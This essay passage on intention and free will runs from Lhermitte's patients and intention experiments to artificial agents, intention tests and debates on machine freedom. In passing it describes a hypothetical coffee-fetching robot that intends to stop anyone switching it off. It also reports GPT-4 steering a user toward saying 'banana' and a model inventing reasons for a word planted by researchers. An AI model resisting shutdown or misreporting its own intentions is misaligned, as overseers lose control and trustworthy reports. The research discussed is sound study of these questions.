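The French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients whose surroundings seemed to control what they did. In *"Utilization behaviour" and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), he put everyday objects in front of people with frontal lobe damage and gave them no instructions. They picked the objects up and used them. A patient given a pair of glasses would put them on, and if given a second pair, would put those on over the first. Lhermitte later took two patients into ordinary settings. One, shown into a bedroom with the bed turned down, got undressed and lay down to sleep.

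The patients may have used the objects because they thought the doctor wanted them to, as some of them said when he asked. In 1989, Tim Shallice and colleagues addressed this possibility by watching a patient who was busy with other tasks while objects lay nearby. The patient still picked them up and used them, though nobody had drawn his attention to them.

The behaviour of Lhermitte's patients fits Dewey's account of habit well. A jug and a glass were enough to make them pour and drink, and healthy people seem to differ mainly in holding such habits back. Holding back resembles Locke's power to suspend a desire while considering it, which the patients appear to have lost. If that power can fail while others survive, it is a better candidate for a separate capacity than the will as a whole. Unlike people with an alien hand, Lhermitte's patients did not disown what they did. They could answer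 the question "Why?", so by Anscombe's test they put on the spectacles intentionally, even though they had apparently lost the power to hold back.

The same glasses on the same table affected a patient and a healthy visitor very differently. The patient's surroundings explain which object he used, but only the state of his brain explains why seeing it was enough to make him use it. His behaviour is therefore evidence that surroundings can prompt intentions, but not that surroundings are part of intentions.

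### How far intentions change conduct

In people without brain damage, psychologists can change an intention and see whether behaviour follows. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. Measured as the difference between two groups' average scores, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36.

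Strengthening people's intentions tends to change what they do, but by considerably less than it changes the intentions. This is good evidence that intentions affect behaviour, although a course that makes smokers more determined to stop may also teach them how to cope with cravings, which may account for some of the change. The experiments also don't show whether Bratman or Sinhababu is right, because questionnaires about how strongly someone intends to exercise may partly measure how much she wants to, or how likely she thinks she is to do it.

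Plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" come closer to a test. Psychologists call them implementation intentions. Ana might plan, "If I reach the corner by the bank, I will cross the road." In a typical experiment, all participants have the same goal but only one group forms such a plan, so any difference in behaviour should come from the plan.

The estimated benefit of planning has shrunk over time in at least one area, healthy eating. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* cites three successive analyses that found average effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. The last figure fell to 0.12 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. Those analyses also included looser kinds of plan, so their figures may not be right for strict if-then plans. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* reports an average effect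 of 0.31 across schoolwork, health and other outcomes. This fell to 0.18 when unusually large results from small studies were left out, and rose to 0.52 when studies with a high risk of bias were excluded.

Planning seems to help, but usually only modestly. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means the average child with a plan does better than about 62 per cent of those without one. For an effect of 0.12, the figure is about 55 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if the plan made no difference.

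Even a modest effect is awkward for Sinhababu if people with a plan neither want the goal more than people without one nor think they are more likely to reach it. He could reply that a plan changes a different belief, about which behaviour will help in which situation. His account already requires such a belief. Ana may have known for years that crossing the road would help, but not connected this with the corner by the bank until she made her plan. The experiments also compare people who have a plan with people who have only a general intention, so they don't test whether deciding adds anything to wanting.

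If-then plans work partly by letting a cue trigger the planned action. When Ana reaches the bank, she can cross the street without reconsidering whether to smoke. As the interaction view holds, the street corner now prompts what would otherwise take an effort of will. But it does so only because she made the plan on Sunday. The same corner has no such effect on another smoker, and Ana would still have the plan if she stayed at home.

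### A hurried walk to a lecture

*"From Jerusalem to Jericho"*, by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), reports the classic experiment on how strongly situations influence behaviour. The researchers sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger by the roadside, or on jobs for graduates. They told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

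Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were just on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Offers of help did not differ significantly by whether a student was about to speak on the Good Samaritan or by the kind of religious outlook he had described in a questionnaire.

This supports Vargas's claim that the capacity to respond to moral reasons varies with circumstances. With only 40 people divided among several conditions, the percentages are rough, and the study could have missed an effect of the talk's topic. Being late not only put pressure on the student but also gave him a reason to hurry, because someone was waiting for him and relying on him. Darley and Batson suggested that some of those who hurried past were conflicted rather than callous.

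The experiment also did not establish what the students intended before they set out. A late student may never have formed any intention about the man in the doorway, because he barely noticed that the man needed help. Or he may have formed one and dropped it when he remembered the time. In either case, the hurry worked by changing what the student noticed or how he weighed it.

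## Whether artificial agents have intentions

Psychologists have to infer people's intentions from what they do and say. Artificial agents are computer systems that select actions towards goals. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists built some that stored their intentions in a list people could read. Most agents today have no such list built in, so researchers have to look for intention in how these systems behave and in what happens inside them.

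### Intentions on a list

Bratman's theory, on which an intention is a plan that resists reconsideration, strongly influenced artificial intelligence. In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed much of it in formal logic. Roughly, an agent in their system is committed to a goal if it believes it has not achieved the goal and keeps pursuing it until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. The agent intends to achieve the goal if it also has a plan that it believes will work.

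Engineers used similar ideas to design belief-desire-intention systems. Such a program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it is supposed to achieve, and which plans it has adopted. Suppose one manages Ana's diary and has adopted a plan for her to take the six o'clock train to her sister's on Friday. It stops comparing trains and works out which ticket to buy. If the railway cancels the train, the program updates its beliefs and looks for another plan. Cano Córdoba (2025) notes in *Towards Responsible AI* that such a program's intentions are easy to find out because its designers made them explicit.

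The program's list of "intentions" has the three features Bratman described. It controls what the program does, it resists reconsideration, and it prompts further planning. A machine can also have something like a separate faculty of will, whether or not people do. If an engineer disabled the part of this program that adopts plans, the program would keep its beliefs and goals but never settle on anything. Patients with akinetic mutism may not lose the power to decide so selectively.

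A list of intentions leaves many decisions open. The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an assistant that simultaneously notices a critical warning from its user's workplace, family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user has not moved for hours. The assistant may have standing commitments about work, family and health, but these do not determine which matter it should raise first. The work warning should probably come first, unless a family member has written that a child is hurt. Bratman could reply that plans are always partial and leave such questions to further reasoning. But a program's designers have to build that reasoning too, and they cannot hope to write rules for every situation.

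### Agents with no part designed to be the will

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a network that developers train first to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and then to follow instructions. A surrounding program gives the network a task, lets it use tools such as a search engine or a code editor, feeds back the results, and repeats this until the task is done. Chai and Railton (2025) stress in *Agency in Humans and AI* that such models begin with fairly generic learning methods rather than hand-written rules. Developers did not design any component of the network to hold intentions or make choices.

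An agent of this kind can write a plan in a file and consult it later, so it too has a sort of list. But a belief-desire-intention program carries out its list by fixed rules, while a language model reads its notes as it reads any other text, and may misread or ignore them. The file, like Ana's diary, is therefore inconclusive evidence of what its writer will do.

A test for intentions should apply to people and machines alike, whatever their parts were designed for. Ana has intentions even though nobody designed a part of her brain to hold them, so we can't conclude that these agents have none just because nobody gave them any.

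### Intended results and side effects

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a test for intention. People act for the sake of a result only if they would have less reason to act if the result were going to happen anyway. For example, Ana crosses the road to keep away from the tobacconist's. If she learned that the shop had closed for good, she would stay on her own side. She may also know that a colleague will see her cross, but being seen is only a side effect, because she would still cross if the colleague were going to see her anyway.

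To make this exact, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent gives each possible result a value, called its utility, and a probability. The expected utility of an action, *EU*, is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a group of outcomes if two conditions hold:

1. For some alternative action *a′*, *EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with those outcomes fixed as a would leave them)*.
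2. No smaller part of the group would be enough to make this true.

In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's is worth nothing, and going to jail is worth −200. They do not give a probability of jail, so suppose that it is 10 per cent if he plants the bomb, that he will not go to jail otherwise, and that the bomb is certain to kill both people. Planting it is then worth

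*100 − (0.1 × 200) = 80.*

The table gives the value to Louis of *not* planting the bomb if one or both people would die anyway. In the last column, he wants both people dead and values each death at 50, so planting the bomb is still worth 80.

| What would happen anyway | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither death | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's death | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's death | 0 | 50 |
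| Both deaths | 100 | 100 |

If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would leave the bomb at home once Rufus's death was certain, because 100 is more than 80. He would not leave it at home if only Sibella's death were certain. He therefore intends to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death is a side effect, even though he is sure it will happen. He would also leave the bomb at home if both deaths were certain, but the second condition excludes that pair because Rufus's death is enough by itself. If he wants both dead, he intends both deaths, because the certainty of one would not stop him, since 50 is less than 80, but the certainty of both would.

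This account treats intention much as Sinhababu does. The calculation uses only values and probabilities, which closely resemble desires and beliefs, and nothing in it corresponds to Bratman's commitment. But the account defines only the intention *with which* someone acts. It does not cover Ana on Sunday night, when she has decided but not yet acted, so Bratman can accept it as an account of something else.

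What an agent intends can also depend on how we describe the situation. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where it will hit a man and stop. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person intends the collision but not the death, since the collision alone would stop the trolley. If we treat them as one event, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest that the second description suits someone who cannot even imagine the collision without the death. That is sensible, but it means we need to know how an agent divides the world into events before we can say what it intends, which is difficult with people and much more difficult with a neural network.

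### Changing the situation and watching

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revised Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and turned it into a test of behaviour. They object that, under the earlier definition, an agent can intend things it has no influence over. For example, a program that recommends videos might earn credit while they play. Some viewers fall asleep and leave the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the program. Under the earlier definition, an agent intends the best outcome it thinks possible, so the only cases in which the program intends people to watch are those where they fall asleep. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in situations where the agent's choice affects it.

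The revised definition also has an odd consequence. If a member of a firing squad knows that the others will kill the prisoner whatever he does, then by this definition he does not intend to cause the death when he fires. Most people would still say that he meant to kill the prisoner, even if a defender of the definition is right that his real aim must be something else, such as obeying orders or being one of the killers.

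The revised definition correctly counts the means to an end as intended. If a robot's job is to fetch coffee, it also intends to get the beans and to stop anyone switching it off before the coffee is ready, because it would skip any of these steps that were already taken care of. Under this definition, intention also depends on what the agent believes. A man driving to murder his uncle may become so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend that death, because he does not know the pedestrian is his uncle and has no wish to hit him.

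It is hard to identify what a trained network believes or values, so Ward and colleagues propose making an outcome certain and seeing whether the system changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for its original behaviour. They prove that this test gives the same answers as their definition of intention in terms of beliefs and values, provided the system always makes the best choice for its goals and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

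They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an observer would naturally say that a successful program is trying to get it. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on this version, the program still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running to get the coin. Another program, trained on levels with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was and no longer headed for the end once it had the coin. The two programs had behaved alike on the standard level, and only moving the coin revealed that their different training had given them different aims.

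Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin unless he was allergic to it. By the test, the model's first answer was intended to get him medical help. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation first towards monkeys and then towards bananas.

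These are single exchanges that illustrate the method, so they give no success rates. One shows how easily the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive into English. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, the model refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, naming the explosive led the model to identify what the text was, or to give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a language model that an outcome is certain also gives it new words to respond to, which can change its behaviour for unrelated reasons.

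The test also attributes intentions to too many systems. A thermostat leaves the boiler off if the room is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more suitable the better we can model a system as a rational agent. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Block's robot, which looks up every response in a table, would also pass the test. The test is best used to identify which results a system acts to bring about, once we have other grounds for thinking that it acts for reasons.

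### Measuring intention over many decisions

An agent that drives a car makes a long series of decisions, and it may make some of them badly. Cano Córdoba proposes a measure that allows for this. At any moment, we can calculate the highest probability of some result that any reasonable way of driving would give, *P_max*, and the lowest, *P_min*. The agent's actual way of driving gives a probability, *P*, somewhere between them. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

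*agency = P_max − P_min*

*intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)*

"Agency" here means how much difference the agent can make. Suppose a car's chance of hitting a pedestrian could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, depending on how it drives, and its actual driving makes the chance 50 per cent. Its agency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and its intention quotient is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8. For a whole journey, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car has more agency.

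He tried this on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view. He had programmed the car to drive to the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. He required an agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, and a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention. In the accident itself the quotient was 0.73 and the agency only 0.18, because on that road the car could hardly have affected the outcome. So he varied the slipperiness of the road, the caution of the pedestrian and whether the truck blocked the view. Over 21 versions of the accident, the average quotient was 0.84 and the agency reached 0.50, which was just enough to conclude that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian.

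A second car, which ignored the pedestrian, had a quotient of 0.53 even after 100 versions. This result was inconclusive, which seems right, since a reckless driver neither aims at a collision nor tries to avoid one. The experiment shows that the measure can detect an aim built into a simple simulation, but not that it would work on an agent whose aims nobody knows, in a world too complicated to model exactly.

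The measure can also give a high score to a side effect. Imagine a delivery robot that can go by the road or through a garden where a dog is asleep. The dog wakes 90 per cent of the time if the robot goes through the garden and 10 per cent of the time if it goes by the road. The robot goes through the garden because it is quicker. Its quotient for waking the dog is 1, the highest possible, though it has no interest in the dog. Varying the circumstances would help, because the robot would take the road on days when the garden was not quicker. But if the garden is always quicker, the quotient stays at 1. Ward and colleagues ask whether the robot would still go through the garden if the dog were going to wake anyway, which directly distinguishes intending to wake the dog from waking it as a side effect.

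Cano Córdoba claims only to measure evidence of intention, and also defines a form of commitment. Roughly, an agent is committed to a result if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while the result is possible but not yet certain. This definition captures what an observer would see of Bratman's plans, but it could not distinguish a car that had decided to hit somebody from a car whose strongest desire at every moment was to do so.

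### Looking inside a language model

Block's example gave a reason to care about how an agent works inside, and researchers can examine and alter a neural network far more freely than a brain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" in the network before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity representing "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

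This experiment shows that a language model can aim at something further ahead even though it produces its text one piece at a time. The planned word was present in the model before it wrote the line and influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers changed the planned word, the line changed too. This is better evidence of a causal role than Libet's recordings, because Libet observed brain activity without altering it. The intervention also went further than the electrodes that gave patients an urge to move, because it redirected a whole line.

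Still, the plan lasted for only one line of verse. The experiment did not test whether it resisted reconsideration or whether the model fitted other plans around it, both of which matter on Bratman's account. Sinhababu could describe the same activity as a preference for a rhyme together with information about which words rhyme. Like the button-pressing experiments, the result shows that something inside the agent prepares for what it does, but does not show whether that something is a separate kind of state.

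Anscombe thought people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. Another Anthropic study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), bears on whether models have anything similar. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally replied that the word was a mistake. But when they also inserted activity representing "bread" into the network at an earlier point, the model more often claimed to have meant the word and made up a reason for it.

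The model seems to have checked the word against a trace of its own earlier processing, because the inserted activity should have made no difference if it had judged only by rereading its answer. Such checking is part of what people do when they say "I didn't mean that". But the model can be wrong, since it claimed an intention that the researchers had planted. It is also unreliable at noticing inserted activity. In a related test, the researchers inserted activity for some concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even when the strength and location of the insertion were chosen to suit it. That falls well short of the knowledge of one's own actions that Anscombe described. But having intentions is different from knowing them, and the rhyming experiment did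 not depend on the model's reports about itself.

### What the agent is

GPT-4 tried to make the user say "banana" because the researchers had told it to. With another instruction, the same network would have tried something else. We therefore need to know what has the intention. It might be the trained network, the character that the network plays in a conversation, or the network together with its instructions, memory and tools.

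The trained network has some stable tendencies. Nobody told GPT-4 in that conversation to send people with chest pain to hospital, so the tendency presumably came from its training. But a company can run the same network in thousands of conversations at once, and it may help one person argue for a new road while helping another argue against it. If the network were the agent, its intentions would be deeply inconsistent, and it would fail Bratman's standards for competent planning. It is more natural to say that the network has dispositions, and that intentions belong to something narrower.

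Some philosophers and computer scientists attribute the intentions to a character the model plays. Murray Shanahan has described language models as playing roles, and Ward and colleagues report his earlier warning against saying too readily that such systems believe, know or intend things. On this view, the helpful assistant who wants the user to say "banana" is like Hamlet, who intends to avenge his father although the actor does not. The comparison works well for a model that only talks, but less well for one with tools, because an agent that deletes a file really deletes it. If an actor playing Hamlet really stabbed somebody, we would ask what the actor intended.

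*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) defines an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment, and influence all three in turn. The paper concludes that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that it might be possible to make one by combining two existing designs, one in which simulated characters remember and reflect on what happens to them and one that plans and carries out chemistry experiments. The history of such an agent would be in its memory files as much as in its network. Newer agents that keep notes and revise their plans come closer to meeting the definition. It is harder to say whether they form goals of their own or only work out how to reach the goals they are given.

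Ferreira adds that a system's components make it an agent only when they are organised so that its behaviour stays directed at an aim, keeps within limits and responds to results. A system may have a model, a memory, tools and a planner, and still store facts without detecting when they are relevant. On his account, agency belongs to the whole system, and no single part does the willing.

If the agent is the whole system, the relational view of intention is more plausible for artificial agents than it is for Ana. Suppose an agent has spent a week reorganising a company's records, and its plan exists only in a file. If someone deletes the file overnight, the network is unchanged but the plan is gone. Adams and Aizawa objected that a notebook merely interacts with its owner's mind, but this network keeps no record of the plan when it is not running, so the file stores the plan as Ana's memory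 would store hers. We can say either that the intention was partly outside the network or that it was wholly inside a larger agent. Ana's body and continuing memory give us a reason to draw the boundary at her skin, whereas an artificial agent's boundary depends partly on which files and tools its owner has connected.

### Whose norms an artificial agent follows

Enactivism explains the mind through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. On this approach, Barandiaran and colleagues held that an agent must maintain itself and succeed or fail by its own norms. In 2024, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions to language models and concluded that they are not autonomous agents, because a language model's own activity does not produce or maintain it and it does not generate its own goals. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, whereas an artificial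 agent that books the wrong train makes its user late but is no worse off itself.

Chai and Railton are more generous. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than a single threshold: representing its environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both have these capacities to a low degree, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some degree of agency. They accept that humans still set most of the final goals of AI agents. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi decides only how to get there. But they do not think this dependence on humans is essential to artificial agency, since people and animals form new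 final goals as well as new means.

The enactivist can reply that the robot vacuum cleaner has a goal only in the sense that its owner wants a clean floor. Ana, unlike the robot, now has something at stake in how she acts. This is a better reply than saying that the robot's goals came from outside, because evolution and upbringing gave Ana hers. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing power would come closer to having something at stake, because it would stop running if it failed. But people would still make and repair its machines, whereas a living thing rebuilds its own parts.

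This is a serious objection to the idea that artificial agents have interests or values of their own, but it is less clear that it counts against their having intentions. A courier who does not care whether a parcel arrives, and delivers it only because his employer tells him to, still intends to deliver it. The enactivist will reply that he can take on his employer's aim only because he has aims of his own, such as earning a living. That is true of couriers, but the rhyming experiment suggests that a system can settle on an end and choose the steps that lead to it with nothing at stake for itself. Doing so is a large part of what we mean when we say that the courier intends to deliver the parcel.

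## Whether artificial agents could have free will

A courier who intends to deliver a parcel is normally also free not to deliver it, but an artificial agent might have the intention without the freedom. Suppose Ana asks an agent built on a language model to book her the cheapest train to her sister's on Friday. The booking page has a box to tick for a student discount, but Ana is not a student. If the agent leaves the box empty, was it up to the agent whether to tick it?

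### List's conditions in a machine

List thinks artificial agents could have free will. He holds that anything with intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control has it. In his view, we should check for these in a machine much as we do in a person, by asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to describe it as having them. The machine wouldn't need a power to overrule the laws of nature, since he thinks people have no such power either.

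To have beliefs and desires, as an intentional agent does, the booking agent would need internal states that represent the fares and the fact that Ana isn't a student, and others that represent the goal of getting a cheap ticket. Critics point out that language models give inconsistent answers when people rephrase a question, which suggests that the models have no stable beliefs. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a network trained only to predict text may still form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that track places and dates regardless of the prompt's wording. This is some evidence that language models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have goals.

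List bases his case for alternative possibilities on how we explain actions. When we explain an action by an agent's goals, we assume that the agent had several options, compared them and chose one. Engineers assume the same when they ask why a driverless car went through a junction rather than stopping. List therefore thinks that anyone who needs goals to explain what a machine did has already assumed that it had alternatives.

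This is less convincing for machines than for people. An engineer can save the booking agent's exact state, including the random numbers that help select its words, and run a copy ahead of the original. If the copy leaves the box empty, the original will too, as long as both receive the same inputs. List would answer, as he does for people, that both options remain open at the level of goals and choices. But he can't dismiss the difficulty as far-fetched, because saving an agent's state is ordinary engineering, whereas the scanner that could read Ana's future in her brain was imaginary.

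Causal control is the easiest condition to test. Suppose that changing the agent's record of whether Ana is a student changes whether the agent ticks the box, while small changes to the numbers inside the network usually don't. Then the record explains the action better than the low-level details do. List, following other philosophers, calls such a record a control variable.

Another objection is that many artificial agents act only when someone prompts them. Sven Nyholm argues that we should describe what they do as a collaboration in which people initiate and supervise the machine's agency. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody had listed in advance. The hibernation comparison answers the point about prompting but not the one about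 supervision, because nobody supervises the animal when it wakes.

### Martela's two agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University, argued in 2025 that some agents already meet List's conditions. He discussed two cases. One is Voyager, which plays Minecraft, a video game of exploring, gathering materials and building. Voyager uses a language model to set itself tasks, plan them and change its tactics when something goes wrong. The other is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone with the abilities of existing drones.

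In the abstract of his paper, printed in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela argues that the only viable way to explain the behavior of the two agents he discusses is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will. He does not claim that either agent is conscious or has "physical free will", meaning intentions that alter physical chains of causes.

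Voyager is a better case than Spitenik because it exists, while Spitenik can only show what we would say about a drone that behaved as Martela describes. When Voyager needs wood, an observer who assumes its goal is to get some can predict that it will head for the trees. Reading the network's billions of numbers would not help the observer predict this.

It is also unclear how much is up to Voyager. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier proposes calling a system an "agent" only if things can be "up to" it, and questions whether language models qualify. In that sense, it may be up to Voyager which tree to cut down, but not whether to explore, because its designers wrote that aim into its instructions.

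In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) looked for free will in a language model's moral reasoning. Porter gave the model moral dilemmas, with its settings fixed so that the same input would always produce the same output, and then added a personal relationship or social pressure to the story. The model revised its judgements in response to new information and to inconsistencies in its earlier answers. Porter concludes that a deterministic system can have a degree of free will, understood as deliberating, keeping to its values and responding to reasons.

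Social pressure is often a bad reason to change one's mind, and someone who gives way whenever a friend objects is not especially free. So the test also needs cases in which the right response is to stand firm. Porter describes the model as feeling discomfort at its own inconsistencies, but a revised answer is not evidence of discomfort.

### Whether a useful description is enough

List and Martela both argue from what we need to assume to explain a machine. A critic can object that a useful assumption may still be false. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes mental states that mean something to the subject who has them from *derived intentionality*, which a thing has only because people interpret it as being about something. A railway timetable is about trains in this sense. If the booking agent's "aims" are derived in the same way, it has them only because we interpret its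 behaviour as purposeful.

In the latest version of his account, List says that the need for such explanations is "indicative" of agency, not "constitutive" of it. The need is evidence that something is an agent, but it isn't what makes it one. Dennett, by contrast, sometimes treated successful prediction as all there is to being an agent.

The reply is good, but List still has to say when the evidence is strong enough. In 2024 he required that viewing the machine as a choosing agent be indispensable, but by 2025 he asked only for good explanatory reasons for viewing it that way. He wants to exclude thermostats and chess computers. He says we can describe a chess computer by a rule that assigns a move to every position, without mentioning choice.

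But nobody could write out that rule as a list, because chess has far too many positions. If a rival explanation only has to exist in principle, the arithmetic inside a language model explains every word it produces, and no artificial agent passes. If people have to be able to use the explanation, a strong chess computer passes, as Voyager does, because we can hardly predict its moves without assuming that it is trying to win. List admits in a note that the rule may still depend on the computer's goal. He could avoid the problem by allowing free will to come in degrees, as Chai and Railton do for agency, and granting the chess computer very little of it.

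### Autonomy, consciousness and feeling

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science in Tehran, argues that List has described something less than free will. It distinguishes three levels:

1. *Functional autonomy* is the flexible pursuit of fixed ends without moment-to-moment supervision.
2. *Robust free will* adds the ability to revise one's ultimate ends in the light of what one values.
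3. *Moral responsibility* adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

The paper puts every current system, including the most advanced language models, at the level of functional autonomy. It also warns of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which a company answers a complaint by saying the system made the decision.

The paper's criticism that List leaves values and reasons with no causal role is mistaken, because his third condition requires an agent's beliefs and goals to make a difference to what it does. The complaint that he confuses autonomy with the freedom needed for responsibility is also partly unfair, because List says explicitly that free will is not enough for responsibility. A reasonable reply is that most people who hear that a machine has free will won't know about this qualification.

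The more important claim in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* is that revising one's ends requires consciousness, because nothing matters to a system that feels nothing. The paper supports this with surveys in which people credited robots with free will only if they thought the robots were conscious. In a study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, the link people made between consciousness and free will depended on emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.

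List treats consciousness as separate from free will. Others can establish from the outside whether a system has free will, while consciousness is what it is like to be that system. He thinks we can consistently imagine a being that chooses and controls its actions without having experiences, or one that has experiences but controls nothing.

Surveys can't refute this, since people may be wrong about what free will requires. But in 2024 List recommended his conditions partly because they capture key features of the commonsense notion, so he has some reason to care what ordinary people think. He could suggest that people treat consciousness as a sign of something else, such as the ability to care, which on Sripada's account involves emotions. Researchers haven't settled whether a machine could have states that function like emotions without feeling anything, and they have no agreed way to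 find out.

### Values that somebody else installed

If the booking agent leaves the box empty, this may be because a company trained it to be honest. According to the 2026 critique, which follows the libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and an end supplied by developers is not the machine's own, however cleverly the machine pursues it.

Ana's honesty also came from outside, since her parents taught it to her before she could judge whether it was worth having. If values that come from outside can't be one's own, nobody has values of their own. For this reason, List rejects Kane's requirement, and Wolf made a similar point about JoJo, the dictator's son.

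Machines can do more than what people put into them. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It improved as its developers removed human guidance, and it found entirely new moves. But it never considered whether winning was worthwhile, so a system can be very inventive in how it pursues a goal without changing the goal its makers gave it.

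Still, developers have more control over a model than parents have over a child. Parents compete with friends, teachers and strangers for influence, and they can't undo what they have done. Developers can test a model on thousands of questions, adjust it until they like the answers, and adjust it again after people have started using it. Of Pereboom's cases, this is more like the one where neuroscientists program Plum than the one where his community raises him. The difference between training and upbringing is smaller than it looks, though, because training is imprecise and can produce aims that nobody wanted.

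Children are also born with hungers, fears and temperaments that can make them resist what their parents teach, whereas a language model starts training without caring about anything.

The most serious difference is that a person can keep revising the values she was taught. By forty, Ana may have dropped half of what her parents taught her, because she has met people who live differently and seen how her own choices turned out. In most current systems, a conversation does not change the trained network, and its values change only when developers train it again. This limits the machine's ability to correct its values, which counts against its freedom regardless of where those values came from.

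The limit need not be permanent. Suppose the booking agent keeps notes, and after months of complaints from exhausted passengers it starts to prefer a slightly more expensive train that lets people sleep. It would then have revised one aim in light of another, which is how Watson thought people revise their values. But the agent's owner might well treat the change as a fault and reverse it, which parents can't do when they object to a grown daughter's new values.

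### What each position implies

The main accounts of intention and free will disagree about the booking agent partly because they look for different facts.

| Position | What it implies for the agent | What would decide the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The will is a separate power | It has no free will if its computations settle what it does | Whether its exact state, random numbers and inputs fix every output |
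| Intention is a planning state | It can intend, whether or not it is free | Whether it keeps to a plan when it could reconsider, and fits other steps around it |
| Intention is a pattern in conduct | It acts intentionally if its steps serve an aim | Whether it changes its steps to suit new obstacles while keeping the aim |
| Freedom is acting from one's values | It is free only when it does more than follow instructions | Whether it has lasting cares that can override an instruction |
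| Freedom is a set of dispositions | It could have ticked the box, even if it is deterministic | Whether the same network does so in enough fair trials |
| Freedom is partly a relation to surroundings | How free it is varies with its tools, memory and setting | Whether changing these alters its control while the network stays the same |

Some of these facts are easier to check in a machine than in a person. Nobody can put Ana back outside the tobacconist's on Thursday, in the same state, and see what she does when a policeman is standing in the doorway, but engineers can restore the booking agent to a saved state, add a fraud warning to the page, and run it a thousand times. This would show how well the agent responds to one kind of reason, though it would not satisfy anyone who thinks freedom requires an open future.

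The test for values needs more care, because an agent that refuses an instruction to tick the box may have a lasting concern for honesty or may only be following an earlier instruction from its developer. Varying the instructions could help distinguish these explanations. It could not show whether the agent feels anything about honesty, and Sripada's account would also require the agent to have such feelings.

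### Who answers for what an agent does

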